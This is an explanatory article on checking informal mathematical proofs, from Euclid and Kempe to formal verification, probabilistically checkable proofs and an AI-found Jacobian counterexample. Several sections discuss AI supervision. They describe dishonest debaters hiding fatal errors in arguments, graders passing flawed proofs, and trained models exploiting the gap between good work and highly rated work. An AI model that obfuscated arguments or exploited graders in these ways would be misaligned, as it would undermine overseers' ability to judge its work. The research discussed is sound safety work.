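# Verifying multi-step reasoning and informal mathematical proofs

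## What an informal proof is and how it is checked

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given other statements that mathematicians already accept. Nearly all proofs in journals, textbooks and examination scripts are informal, meaning that they are written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers and leave out the routine parts. Logicians define a proof more strictly, as a chain of deductions from axioms by fixed rules. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) uses the working definition "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader".

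Under that definition, the test depends partly on the reader, and readers can be wrong. Published mathematics contains errors that authors and referees missed, some of them for years. How such errors survive and how much work it takes to find them now matter outside mathematics too, because developers train and judge AI models on long arguments that a person or another model has to grade.

### A proof in six lines

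Around 300 BC Euclid proved that the prime numbers never run out. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly.) A modern version of the proof goes like this:

1. Take any finite list of primes.
2. Let P be the product of all the primes on the list, and let N = P + 1.
3. Some prime q divides N.
4. If q were on the list, q would divide P as well.
5. Then q would divide N − P = 1, which is impossible.
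6. So q is a prime missing from the list. No finite list contains every prime, and there are infinitely many.

Each numbered line is a step, made up of one claim and the reasons the author gives for it. The division into steps is a convention. Line 5, for example, makes two claims, that q divides the difference and that no prime divides 1, which another author might have put on separate lines.

The proof leaves out a good deal. Line 3 comes with no reason. The reader has to know that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor and notice that N is above 1. Conrad proves the first fact separately, by induction, in *The Infinitude of the Primes*. Line 5 relies on the rule that a number dividing two others also divides their difference. Line 6 goes from "every finite list misses a prime" to "there are infinitely many", which takes a small extra argument. Euclid claimed only the first, weaker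 statement, as Siegmund-Schultze points out in *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes*. Euclid also left steps out. The original proof treats separately the case where N is itself prime, and that case requires N to be larger than every prime on the list, which Euclid never mentions.

Authors leave out routine steps on purpose. A proof with every detail would be too long for other mathematicians to take in, according to *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), a study based on interviews with journal editors. But which steps count as routine depends on the reader. Greiffenhagen repeats a joke by the mathematician Boas about what three colleagues mean by "obvious". The first means that it is obvious, the second that it takes half an hour's work, and the third, John von Neumann, that it takes three months if you are a genius.

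People usually defend informal proofs by saying that a reader may ask "why?" at any step, and the author can then add more steps, in principle down to the axioms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) turns this into a method of checking. The checker tries to derive each step in more detail, following the author's route to the same claim. If the attempt fails, the step is suspect.

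### One altered line

Now replace line 3 with this:

> 3. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so N is itself prime. Call it q.

The rest of the proof is unchanged. Line 3 now gives a reason, but the reason does not support the claim, because a prime that is not on the list might still divide N. If the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, then N is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Even so, the new version reads at least as well as the old one, and arguably better, because the old line 3 gave no reason at all.

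A reader who tests the line on examples could easily miss this. Siegmund-Schultze notes that the claim holds for the first five cases anyone would try, in which the list is the first prime, the first two primes, and so on up to the first five. N is then 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, all of which are prime. A reader who tried the list 3, 5 would see the problem immediately, because N is then 16, which is not prime.

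The altered line appears in a 1908 textbook by the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote that N "is therefore itself prime". Hardy had begun by supposing that the list contained all the primes. Under that supposition the inference is sound, and the proof is meant to reach an absurd result, so Siegmund-Schultze treats the sentence as a teaching error and not a logical one. The same words can be a correct step in one proof and a wrong step in another, depending on an assumption several lines earlier, so someone who checks line 3 in isolation cannot tell whether it is correct.

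The six lines can illustrate four kinds of fault. Misprinting line 5 as "N + P = 1" would be a typo, which the reader corrects from context. The original line 3 has a gap, meaning a place where the text does not say how a claim follows, whether or not it does follow. A competent reader fills this one in a minute. The altered line 3 is an error, meaning a step that does not follow or a statement that is false. The proof's final conclusion is still true, and the repair takes a few words. A false theorem is much worse, because no change to the proof can repair it. An example is the claim that multiplying the first n primes and adding 1 always gives a prime, which the number 30,031 refutes. *Remark on a proof in the Elements* records this claim as a common misunderstanding of Euclid's argument.

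A grader who judges only the final answer (an outcome label, in AI training) would pass the altered proof, because there are infinitely many primes. To catch the fault, the grader has to judge each step (a process label). Line 3 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that makes the derivation unreliable. Lines 4 to 6 follow correctly from line 3.

### Which gaps matter

Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, set out the philosopher Don Fallis's scheme, which sorts gaps by what the author did. A gap is *enthymematic* if the author worked through the details but left them off the page, and *untraversed* if the author never directly checked that the claim follows. It is *inferential* if the argument the author had in mind is not a proof. An inferential gap, which *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) describes as always a mistake, is therefore an error in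 the sense above.

This scheme is awkward to apply because its three categories differ in what the author was thinking, which the reader cannot see on the page. The phrase "It is easy to see that" can introduce any of them. Fallis also held that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with gaps that nobody in the field has ever worked through, though Frans and Kosolosky note that Fallis admitted undeniable examples are hard to cite. They also describe a related habit, which the mathematician Davis called splicing, in which the author cites a known theorem by name and leaves the reader to verify that all its conditions hold.

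Graders need a rule they can apply using only the written proof. Under the rule in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), graders ignore obvious typos, omitted routine algebra and standard theorems cited without proof. A gap counts as critical only if the rest of the proof depends on the step where it occurs and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. Examples of critical gaps include an unjustified "by symmetry", an induction with no base case, and a case analysis that omits a case.

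This rule is about as explicit as such rules get, but it still leaves room for disagreement. Book III of Euclid's *Elements* has a theorem about two lines that cross inside a circle. Euclid proves it when both lines pass through the centre and when neither does, but omits the case where exactly one does. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a project to translate Euclid's proofs faithfully into a computer language, counts that omission as one of 17 gaps in Book III, but notes that what counts as a gap is subjective. Under the 2026 rule, a strict grader could mark Euclid down for the missing case, while a lenient one could say that any competent reader would supply it.

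### Formal proofs

A formal proof removes that kind of judgement because it is written in a computer language such as Lean, and a program checks every inference. *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) defines it as a proof in which every logical inference has been checked back to the fundamental axioms, with no appeal to intuition, even where translating the intuition into logic is routine.

Line 3 of the proof about primes shows the difference. In Lean, the library theorem that supplies a prime divisor of N requires a proof that N is not 1. Proving that requires showing that the product P is not 0, which in turn requires showing that no prime is 0. Human readers take these steps for granted. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives a similar example from school algebra. People see immediately that if a + √b = 2 + √22, with a and b whole numbers, then a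 is 2 and b is 22, but the formal version needs a proof by contradiction.

All this makes formal proofs long. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary proof, and Hales reports that it is remarkably stable from one proof to another. He also cites a calculation that writing out the number 1 in the basic symbols of one well-known twentieth-century system takes over 4 trillion of them. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle, whom Frans and Kosolosky quote, described human mathematics as "a sort of dance around an unwritten formal text".

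A step left out of a proof can also turn out to be unjustified. Euclid's first proposition constructs a triangle from two circles, each passing through the other's centre, and assumes that the circles meet. Hales observes that Euclid's axioms do not justify this. The theorem is true and the picture is convincing, so a reader has little reason to question the step.

### Who does the checking

Authors are the first to check their proofs, and nearly all the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed held them mainly responsible for correctness. But authors are badly placed to find their own mistakes. One interviewee remarked that the mistakes must be hidden somewhere, since the author cannot see them. One or more expert referees then check the paper before a journal accepts it. In mathematics there is often only one referee, who seldom goes through every line. Greiffenhagen found that mistakes in published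 work typically come to light later, when readers turn to the paper because they want to use the result or prove it another way.

Exam graders read and mark many attempts at the same problem, usually with a correct solution beside them. AI developers also pay annotators to judge model outputs, including solutions to mathematical problems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that annotators often earn a fee per example and so have a reason to cut corners. The newest checker is the AI grader, a language model that reads a proof and returns a verdict, a score or a list of faults.

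### Why AI training depends on checking

The generation–verification gap is the amount by which checking an answer is easier than producing it. (It is unrelated to gaps in proofs.) The standard example is Sudoku, which Wei uses in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid means looking once at each row, column and box. Factoring is another example. Finding a factor of 30,031 by trial means dividing by the primes in order until the seventeenth, 59, works, while checking the answer takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, as Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second.

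Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking easier, as when an answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem.

Much current training relies on answer keys. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against tests. The scoring is automatic, but every new task still needs an answer or a test. An answer key is little help for proofs, because the problem usually states the conclusion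 and the grader has to judge the argument.

So the developers need a grader that can judge work without an answer key, and eventually judge work better than it could produce itself. A model that only imitates human solutions will find it hard to surpass them, but one that learns from human verdicts might do so if the people judging can tell good work from bad at a level above their own. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike described the idea that evaluation should be easier than generation as a common theme of proposals for supervising AI on hard tasks. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) is more pessimistic about people, and treats human judgements, like human demonstrations, as a limit on what a model can achieve. It proposes training an automatic evaluator on easier problems and using it to score attempts at harder ones,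 which still requires the evaluator to recognise good work beyond the level of its training examples.

If the grader cannot spot the flaw in the altered proof about primes and passes it, training rewards the model for writing line 3 that way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that people judge difficult tasks poorly even with full information and plenty of time, and that a model trained on their approval can exploit the difference between what is good and what they rate as good.

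Checking an informal proof requires some generation, because the checker must fill each gap the author left. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that generating a solution requires discovering a whole consistent sequence of deductions, while verifying it only requires checking whether a given sequence is valid. This is true of formal proofs, but informal ones also require the checker to fill gaps. The evidence from language models is also mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews methods by which models improve on their own output and finds that they rest on an unstated assumption that verification outperforms generation. It cites work by Stroebl and colleagues showing that this assumption is fragile when the checker is imperfect, and work by West and colleagues on tasks where models generate better than they verify.

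Philosophers disagreed about whether checking a proof is easier than finding one long before language models existed. W. V. Quine wrote that a mathematician hits on a proof by insight and good fortune, and that other mathematicians can check it afterwards. Imre Lakatos, whose reply Greiffenhagen quotes, thought that finding a mistake in an informal proof "requires as much insight and luck as to hit on a proof", and could take decades or even centuries. Quine is plainly right about a six-line proof about prime numbers, but it is less clear whether checking is still easier than proving when the informal argument is long.

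## Theory: when finding a wrong step is as hard as finding a proof

Quine and Lakatos disagreed less than it seems, because they had different kinds of proof in mind. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) accepted that a suitably programmed machine could check a formal proof. He objected to Quine applying this to mathematics as people practise it. Lakatos wrote that checking an ordinary proof is "often" delicate and that finding a mistake may "sometimes" take decades. Someone on Quine's side could accept both statements and still think that checking a proof is usually easier than finding one.

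Most of Lakatos's essay is a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof begins by imagining the solid as a hollow rubber shell, cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat on the blackboard. Anyone picturing a cube will agree that this works. But a cube with a smaller cubical cavity sealed inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4. Cutting out an outer face leaves the surface of the cavity closed, so it will not lie flat. To find the fault, the reader has to invent a solid that the proof's author did not think of. The author can then answer that a solid with a cavity is not a polyhedron (Lakatos calls this monster-barring), and the argument moves from the proof to the definition of a polyhedron.

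Finding an error can therefore take invention. How often it does depends on what makes a step expensive to check.

### Long chains

If each of a proof's n steps is right with probability 1 − e, independently of the others, then all of them are right with probability (1 − e)^n. An author who gets 99.5% of steps right and writes 200 of them produces a flawless proof about 37% of the time. To reach 95%, the author would need an error rate of at most about one step in 3,900.

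Real errors are not independent. One misread definition can make ten steps wrong at once, and for the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more proofs without any errors. Some wrong steps also do little harm, such as the altered line in the proof about primes, which a few words can repair. The 37% illustrates how fast small error rates compound and is not an estimate for published papers.

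Long proofs are also hard to spot-check. If one step in a 200-step proof is wrong, a reader who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and would need to check 100 for an even chance. If 20 steps were wrong, checking ten would find at least one of them about two times in three. Spot checks work well on arguments with many faults, but they can easily miss a single fault that invalidates a proof.

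The same arithmetic applies to refereeing. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of submitted papers have a serious flaw, and that a referee catches half of the flawed papers and passes every sound one. Out of 300 papers, 200 are sound and 50 of the 100 flawed ones get through, so 20% of the accepted papers are flawed. If three referees work independently and each catches half, only 12 or 13 flawed papers get through, and the share drops to about 6%.

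However, readers with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of the flawed papers contain errors that each reader catches 80% of the time, and the other half contain errors that each reader catches 20% of the time. Each reader still catches half overall, but three readers now let through 26 flawed papers, or 11.5% of those accepted. If half of the errors were obvious to every reader and the rest invisible to all of them, the second and third readers would catch nothing new.

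None of this makes checking a proof as hard as finding one. Length makes checking slow and unreliable, but reading 200 steps takes only about 200 times as long as reading one, whereas the author had to find those 200 steps among many more that led nowhere. For Lakatos to be right, a single step has to be hard to check.

### Filling a gap

A program can check a formal proof line by line, in time roughly proportional to the proof's length. Finding a formal proof is much harder. Deciding whether a given statement has a formal proof no longer than a given limit is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence, which here is the proof itself. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated into this one, so a fast general way of finding short proofs would solve all of them fast.

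Sudoku gives an example of such a translation. If a grid is solvable, the statement "this grid has a solution" has a short proof, consisting of the finished grid and a check that it obeys the rules. If it isn't, the statement has no proof. A program that quickly found short proofs would therefore quickly solve Sudokus of any size. Most computer scientists believe that no such program exists, but nobody has proved it. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many individual proofs are easy to find.

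This is a precise version of Quine's view, and it holds when the proof is written out in full. When an informal proof has a gap, the checker has to find the missing steps, which is a small proof search.

To estimate roughly how the search grows with the size of a gap, suppose each point in an argument has ten plausible next moves and only one of them leads to a proof. A gap of three missing steps leaves 1,000 sequences to try, and a gap of ten leaves 10 billion. If the author writes down the statement reached halfway through the ten steps, the reader has two gaps of five steps each, with 200,000 sequences in total. Mathematicians do not search blindly, so the real numbers are far smaller. Even so, the size of the largest gap matters more than the number of pages, and one well-placed intermediate statement can save the reader nearly all of the work.

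Greiffenhagen retells a story from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in which a professor calls a fact obvious and a student asks whether it really is. The professor thinks for 20 minutes, the time it takes to fill the gap, and says yes. In the extreme case, a proof that consists only of the words "the theorem is obvious" leaves the reader to prove the theorem.

So far the missing piece has existed, but if the step is false, the search for it never succeeds. The altered line, for example, claims that N is prime because no prime on the list divides it. A reader who tries to derive this will fail, but a reader can also spend an hour or a month failing to derive a step that is true but difficult. A refutation settles the matter, in this case the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, for which N is divisible by 59. There is also no general rule for when to give up, because logicians proved in the 1930s that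 no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof.

Confirming a correct proof is therefore a different task from finding the error in an incorrect one. The reader of a correct proof has a series of true statements to prove, and proving each one brings them closer to the end. In an incorrect proof, the reader loses this help at the wrong step.

### Errors that nobody can locate

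A reader can also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Testing whether 30,031 is prime gives a small example. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves remainder 1. For N = 30,031 the remainder is 21,335, so the number is not prime. The calculation takes about two dozen multiplications if one keeps only the remainder each time, and it does not identify any factors.

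Now suppose somebody argues as follows:

> 30,031 has no prime factor below 100. It has none from 100 to 173 either. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is a little over 173. So 30,031 is prime.

The last inference is sound, so one of the two claims about factors must be false, but Fermat's test does not show which. For a number this small, a few minutes of trial division is enough to find out.

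Barnes and Christiano make the same point in *Debate update* (2020) with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Tests show that it is composite, but nobody knew its factors in 2020. In their example, a dishonest arguer picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

Anyone who could always tell whether the claim about factors below X was false could use that ability to factor the number, by bisection. With 30,031 the search starts with the range from 2 to 173:

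- "No prime factor below 87" is false, so there is a factor between 2 and 86.
- "No prime factor below 44" is true, which leaves 44 to 86.
- "No prime factor below 65" is false, which leaves 44 to 64.
- Four more questions, with X equal to 54, 59, 62 and 60, leave only 59.

Factoring RSA-2048 would take about a thousand questions, each of which would have to be answered correctly, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. Lakatos compared the effort of finding a mistake with the effort of finding a proof. Here, finding the mistake takes far more effort than writing the false argument, which takes a minute.

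Barnes and Christiano came to this example through work on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person judges between them. The full argument may be too long for the judge to read, so the debaters break it into parts, choose one they disagree on, and repeat until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to decide. The honest debater has to know which part to dispute. Earlier theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, which guaranteed that the honest one would know.

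The project tested the method on physics questions with human debaters and judges. The dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they were studying. The honest debater could only reply that each step had some small chance of being wrong.

That reply was more of a problem because honest arguments were long and fragile too. The project wrote out two honest arguments as trees, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims. A step sampled from either side's argument nearly always holds up, just as ten checks of a 200-step proof usually find no error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument of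 this kind only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

They also concede that the factoring example makes the problem look worse than it is. An honest debater might persuade the judge that the proof behind a primality test is much easier to inspect than a claim about the factors of a huge number. If so, finding no mistake in that proof is evidence in its favour. The physics arguments did not differ so obviously in how easy they were to inspect, so they are stronger evidence of the problem. But they are evidence about deliberate obfuscation under the rules of one kind of debate, and most people who write mathematical proofs are trying to be understood.

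### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which nobody has to point to the flaw. One debater, the prover Alice, makes the argument. The other, the estimator Bob, only says how likely each part is to be true. A debate runs like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
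2. Alice splits her argument into q subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue for d rounds. At the end, human judgement settles the last claim.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimates in one round are inconsistent with his estimate in the previous round and she has predicted the direction of the inconsistency. Bob loses whatever she gains. She may also receive points at the start, and is more likely to if Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

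Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice must pick one, and she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. She earns very little, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

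The same tactic works against an honest Alice whose argument is correct but sensitive to small errors. Bob can make the conclusion look doubtful by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim. The main theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer flips with probability at most ε, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρ × ε.

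Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with drug trials. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning a sixth of all studies is enough to threaten the majority. If that sixth is chosen at random from the favourable studies, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned and the majority is lost every time, so ρ is 4. The same calculation gives a much worse ρ for a mathematical proof. Suppose a proof needs all 200 of its steps, and one step chosen at random is made false. Each step has a 1-in-200 chance of being the false one and the proof fails every time, so ρ is 200. In general, a claim that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ equal to q.

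The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ^d. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, the full argument has 1,000 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, a useful signal takes on the order of 64 debates. If every subclaim is necessary, as in a strict chain of reasoning, ρ is 10 and it takes on the order of 1,000, so the protocol no longer has an advantage over reading everything.

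The theorem has two halves. First, an honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer all her own subclaims, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, some Bob with computing needs not too far above hers can hold her average earnings to at most the fraction of questions she answers correctly, times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error term. The second half does not require stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making her argument delicate. The stability requirement only disadvantages true arguments that happen to be delicate.

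Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that mathematical proofs are likely examples of arguments that depend precisely on every part, and they suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims. They also note that the guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one, and that Bob's computing needs include a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to be very small. Finally, they note that the theorem proves a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct him, because each step requires the true answers.

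Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but wrote, in comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's general-audience summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that the protocol does not solve the 2020 examples and that its stability condition excludes any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Barnes also acknowledged that the honest debaters in 2020 may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover–estimator games and found that they settled into degenerate strategies, which either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no useful information.

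Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used formal checking while working on the paper, and their acknowledgements credit Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### A counterexample anyone can check

Other results, at the opposite extreme, took decades to find and take minutes to check. A good example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These are rules that turn, say, three numbers (x, y, z) into three new numbers using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks small volumes near each point, with a minus sign if it also mirrors them. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map sends no two points near it to the same place. The conjecture goes back to 1939, when Keller asked whether a polynomial map with the same non-zero determinant everywhere must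 have a polynomial inverse.

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map F has these components:

- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Every term that contains x or y vanishes, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, and the components are:

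- first: −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- second: −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different points have the same image, so F has no inverse of any kind. (A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), goes to the same place.)

We also need to check that the determinant is constant. A computer algebra system does this instantly. Multiplying out the nine partial derivatives by hand is tedious, but *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives a shorter method, following a geometric explanation by David Speyer. It builds F from five simple changes of variable. Each multiplies volumes by a factor that is easy to work out, and the determinant of F is the product of these factors.

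| Change of variables | Factor |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) to (x, s, t), where s = xy and t = x²z | x³ |
| (x, s, t) to (x, γ, u), where γ = 2 − 3s − t and u = 1 + s | 1 |
| (x, γ, u) to (x, γ, w), where w = γu | γ |
| (x, γ, w) to (C, P, Q), where C = γx, P = −3w² + 4w + 2γ and Q = −w³ + w² + γw | 2γ² |
| (C, P, Q) to (C, P/C, Q/C²) | 1/C³ |

Since C = γx, everything cancels and the product is 2. The map F lists the same three components in reverse order, which changes the sign, so its determinant is −2. The last row divides by C, so the calculation covers only points where C is not zero. But the determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 at all those points, it equals −2 everywhere.

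Finding the map was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao estimates how unlikely a blind search would be to succeed. For a general map of degree seven in three variables, the determinant can have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients must vanish for it to be constant. (The post gives 1,299, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Each of the map's three components has only 120 coefficients, which gives 360 unknowns, far fewer than the number of equations. Tao writes that, presented this way, the construction looks like a "massive miracle".

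Others had confirmed the result by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, as Roytburg reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). A formal check in the proof assistant Isabelle followed almost at once. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated July 21, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) wrote out all nine derivatives and proved that the determinant is −2 and that the three points share an image. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged.

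How hard something is to find depends a great deal on what the searcher already knows. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to see how someone could have found the map without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reaches essentially the same map in a few pages of elementary algebra by making the simplest choice at each stage. But the starting point came from Alpöge's answer. Van den Essen's former student Stefan Maubach had pointed out that the map's third component was a "fake coordinate" because it has x as a factor, which cannot happen in an invertible map. That told van den Essen what kind of polynomial to begin with. Knowing the answer reduced decades of searching to a short derivation but barely changed the work needed to check the map.

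A reader needs a counterexample like this to show that a step is false. Suppose a paper from 2020 contained the line "since the determinant of this map in three variables is a non-zero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse". A referee could have objected at once that the line assumed an unproved conjecture, but to show that the inference was invalid, the referee would have had to solve a problem that had been open for 81 years.

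### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Ten random checks usually miss a single bad step among 200. Around 1990, computer scientists found a way to rewrite a formal proof so that a fault in one place shows up almost everywhere. The rewritten proofs are called probabilistically checkable proofs.

The main idea is to turn lists into polynomials. Suppose two lists of 200 numbers differ in a single entry. Each list has exactly one polynomial of degree at most 199 whose values at 1, 2, ..., 200 are its entries. We can extend both lists by adding the values of their polynomials at about a million further points, using remainders modulo a prime slightly larger than a million to keep the numbers small. Two different polynomials of degree at most 199 can agree at no more than 199 points, so the extended lists differ in more than 99.98% of places, and comparing them at one random place will almost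 certainly tell them apart.

A full construction encodes every line of a formal proof in a similar way and adds values that let the checker test whether the string encodes a polynomial and whether the encoded lines obey the rules of logic. The resulting theorem, from 1992, states that if a statement has a formal proof of a given length, some encoding of that proof passes every test, and if it has no such proof, any string fails at least half the time. Each test reads only a fixed number of symbols, however long the proof is. Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of accepting a statement without such a proof to less than one in a million.

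This is little help to someone reading an informal proof. The encoding needs an exact rule for when one line follows from earlier ones, and a phrase like "by a standard argument" doesn't give one. Someone must first fill every gap, which is the laborious part, and then process the entire proof to encode it. By then an ordinary program can check the formal proof in time proportional to its length, so random tests help only someone who lacks the time even for that. A failed test also doesn't show which line is wrong.

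The same obstacle appears in prover–estimator debate. Replying to comments on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving noted that this kind of encoding would always produce plenty of independent evidence, and therefore a stable argument. The theorem prevents this by requiring Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims. A single value in the encoding can depend on the whole proof, so a debater who understands the argument but has never written it out in full may be unable to calculate it.

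### When the two costs are equal

Finding a wrong step is as hard as finding a proof when the proof leaves out most of the argument, because checking the suspect step then means proving something close to the theorem itself. If the step is false, the reader has to find a refutation, which can be harder than anything the author did. In both cases, the difficulty arises only if the reader works alone and has to settle whether the step is right. A reader who may withhold belief has a much easier job. In the factoring example, Fermat's test is enough to reject the argument, and only someone who wants to identify the false claim has to find a factor.

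Referees are usually in the easier position because they can question the author. According to Greiffenhagen, they seldom find straightforward mistakes and more often find passages they cannot follow. The author then has to supply the missing argument. Authors often do, but occasionally they withdraw the paper instead. Two referees spent a summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he had worked on for about seven years, and emailed him questions every day.

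Ordinary proofs also have mostly small gaps, because authors write down the intermediate statements that took them longest to find and leave out what their readers can reconstruct. Many false steps fail on the first unusual example, as the altered line about primes does on the list 3, 5. Quine is therefore right that most proofs are easier to check than to discover. But Lakatos is right about the steps that an author confidently asserts without an argument, and a reader may not recognise those steps in advance. A grader who must mark the first error in a finished text, and cannot question the author, will sometimes have to do the mathematics that the author skipped.

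## Case reports: published proofs that were wrong

Some wrong proofs stayed in print for decades while specialists read them, taught them and built on them. The error is often easy to understand once someone points it out, so the papers that correct such proofs are good evidence of what capable readers skip.

### Kempe's four colours

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that country, X, aside, coloured the rest of the map, and then put X back. If its neighbours use three colours or fewer, X can have any colour they don't use.

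If X's neighbours use all four colours, Kempe frees one by swapping two colours in part of the map. He starts from a blue neighbour and collects every country connected to it by a chain of blue and green countries. Swapping blue and green throughout this region keeps the colouring legal, because every country bordering the region is red or yellow. One swap is always enough when X has four neighbours. With five neighbours, one colour appears twice, and Kempe sometimes needs two swaps at once.

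Two swaps can interfere with each other, as they do on this map of nine countries:

| Country | Colour | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| X | none yet | A, B, C, D, E (in that order) |
| A | red | X, B, E, P, Q |
| B | blue | X, A, C, P |
| C | yellow | X, B, D, P, S |
| D | green | X, C, E, Q, S |
| E | blue | X, A, D, Q |
| P | green | A, B, C, Q, S |
| Q | yellow | A, D, E, P, S |
| S | red | C, D, P, Q |

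A red–yellow chain runs A–Q–S–C and a red–green chain runs A–P–S–D. Swapping red with yellow around A would turn C red, and swapping red with green would turn D red, so neither swap frees a colour for X. But the first chain separates B's blue–green region from D, and the second separates E's blue–yellow region from C. Kempe therefore swapped blue and green around B, and blue and yellow around E. B turns green, E turns yellow, and C and D keep their colours, so X can be blue.

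Each swap is legal on its own. But the first also turns P blue, the second turns Q blue, and P borders Q. Making the swaps one after the other does not help. Once P is blue, the red–green wall has a hole in it. E's blue–yellow region now runs through Q and P to C, and the second swap turns C blue, so X again has neighbours of all four colours. (The map does have a four-colouring: X and P blue, A and D red, B, E and S green, C and Q yellow.)

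Percy Heawood published a larger map with this fault in 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, suggests two reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Kempe's 16 diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions, so the paper never works through a difficult map. The paper is also almost entirely prose, which makes the argument hard to verify. The easier case may also have helped hide the fault. The website Theorem of the Day points out that when four neighbours use four colours, no colour repeats, so the conflict over a repeated colour cannot arise.

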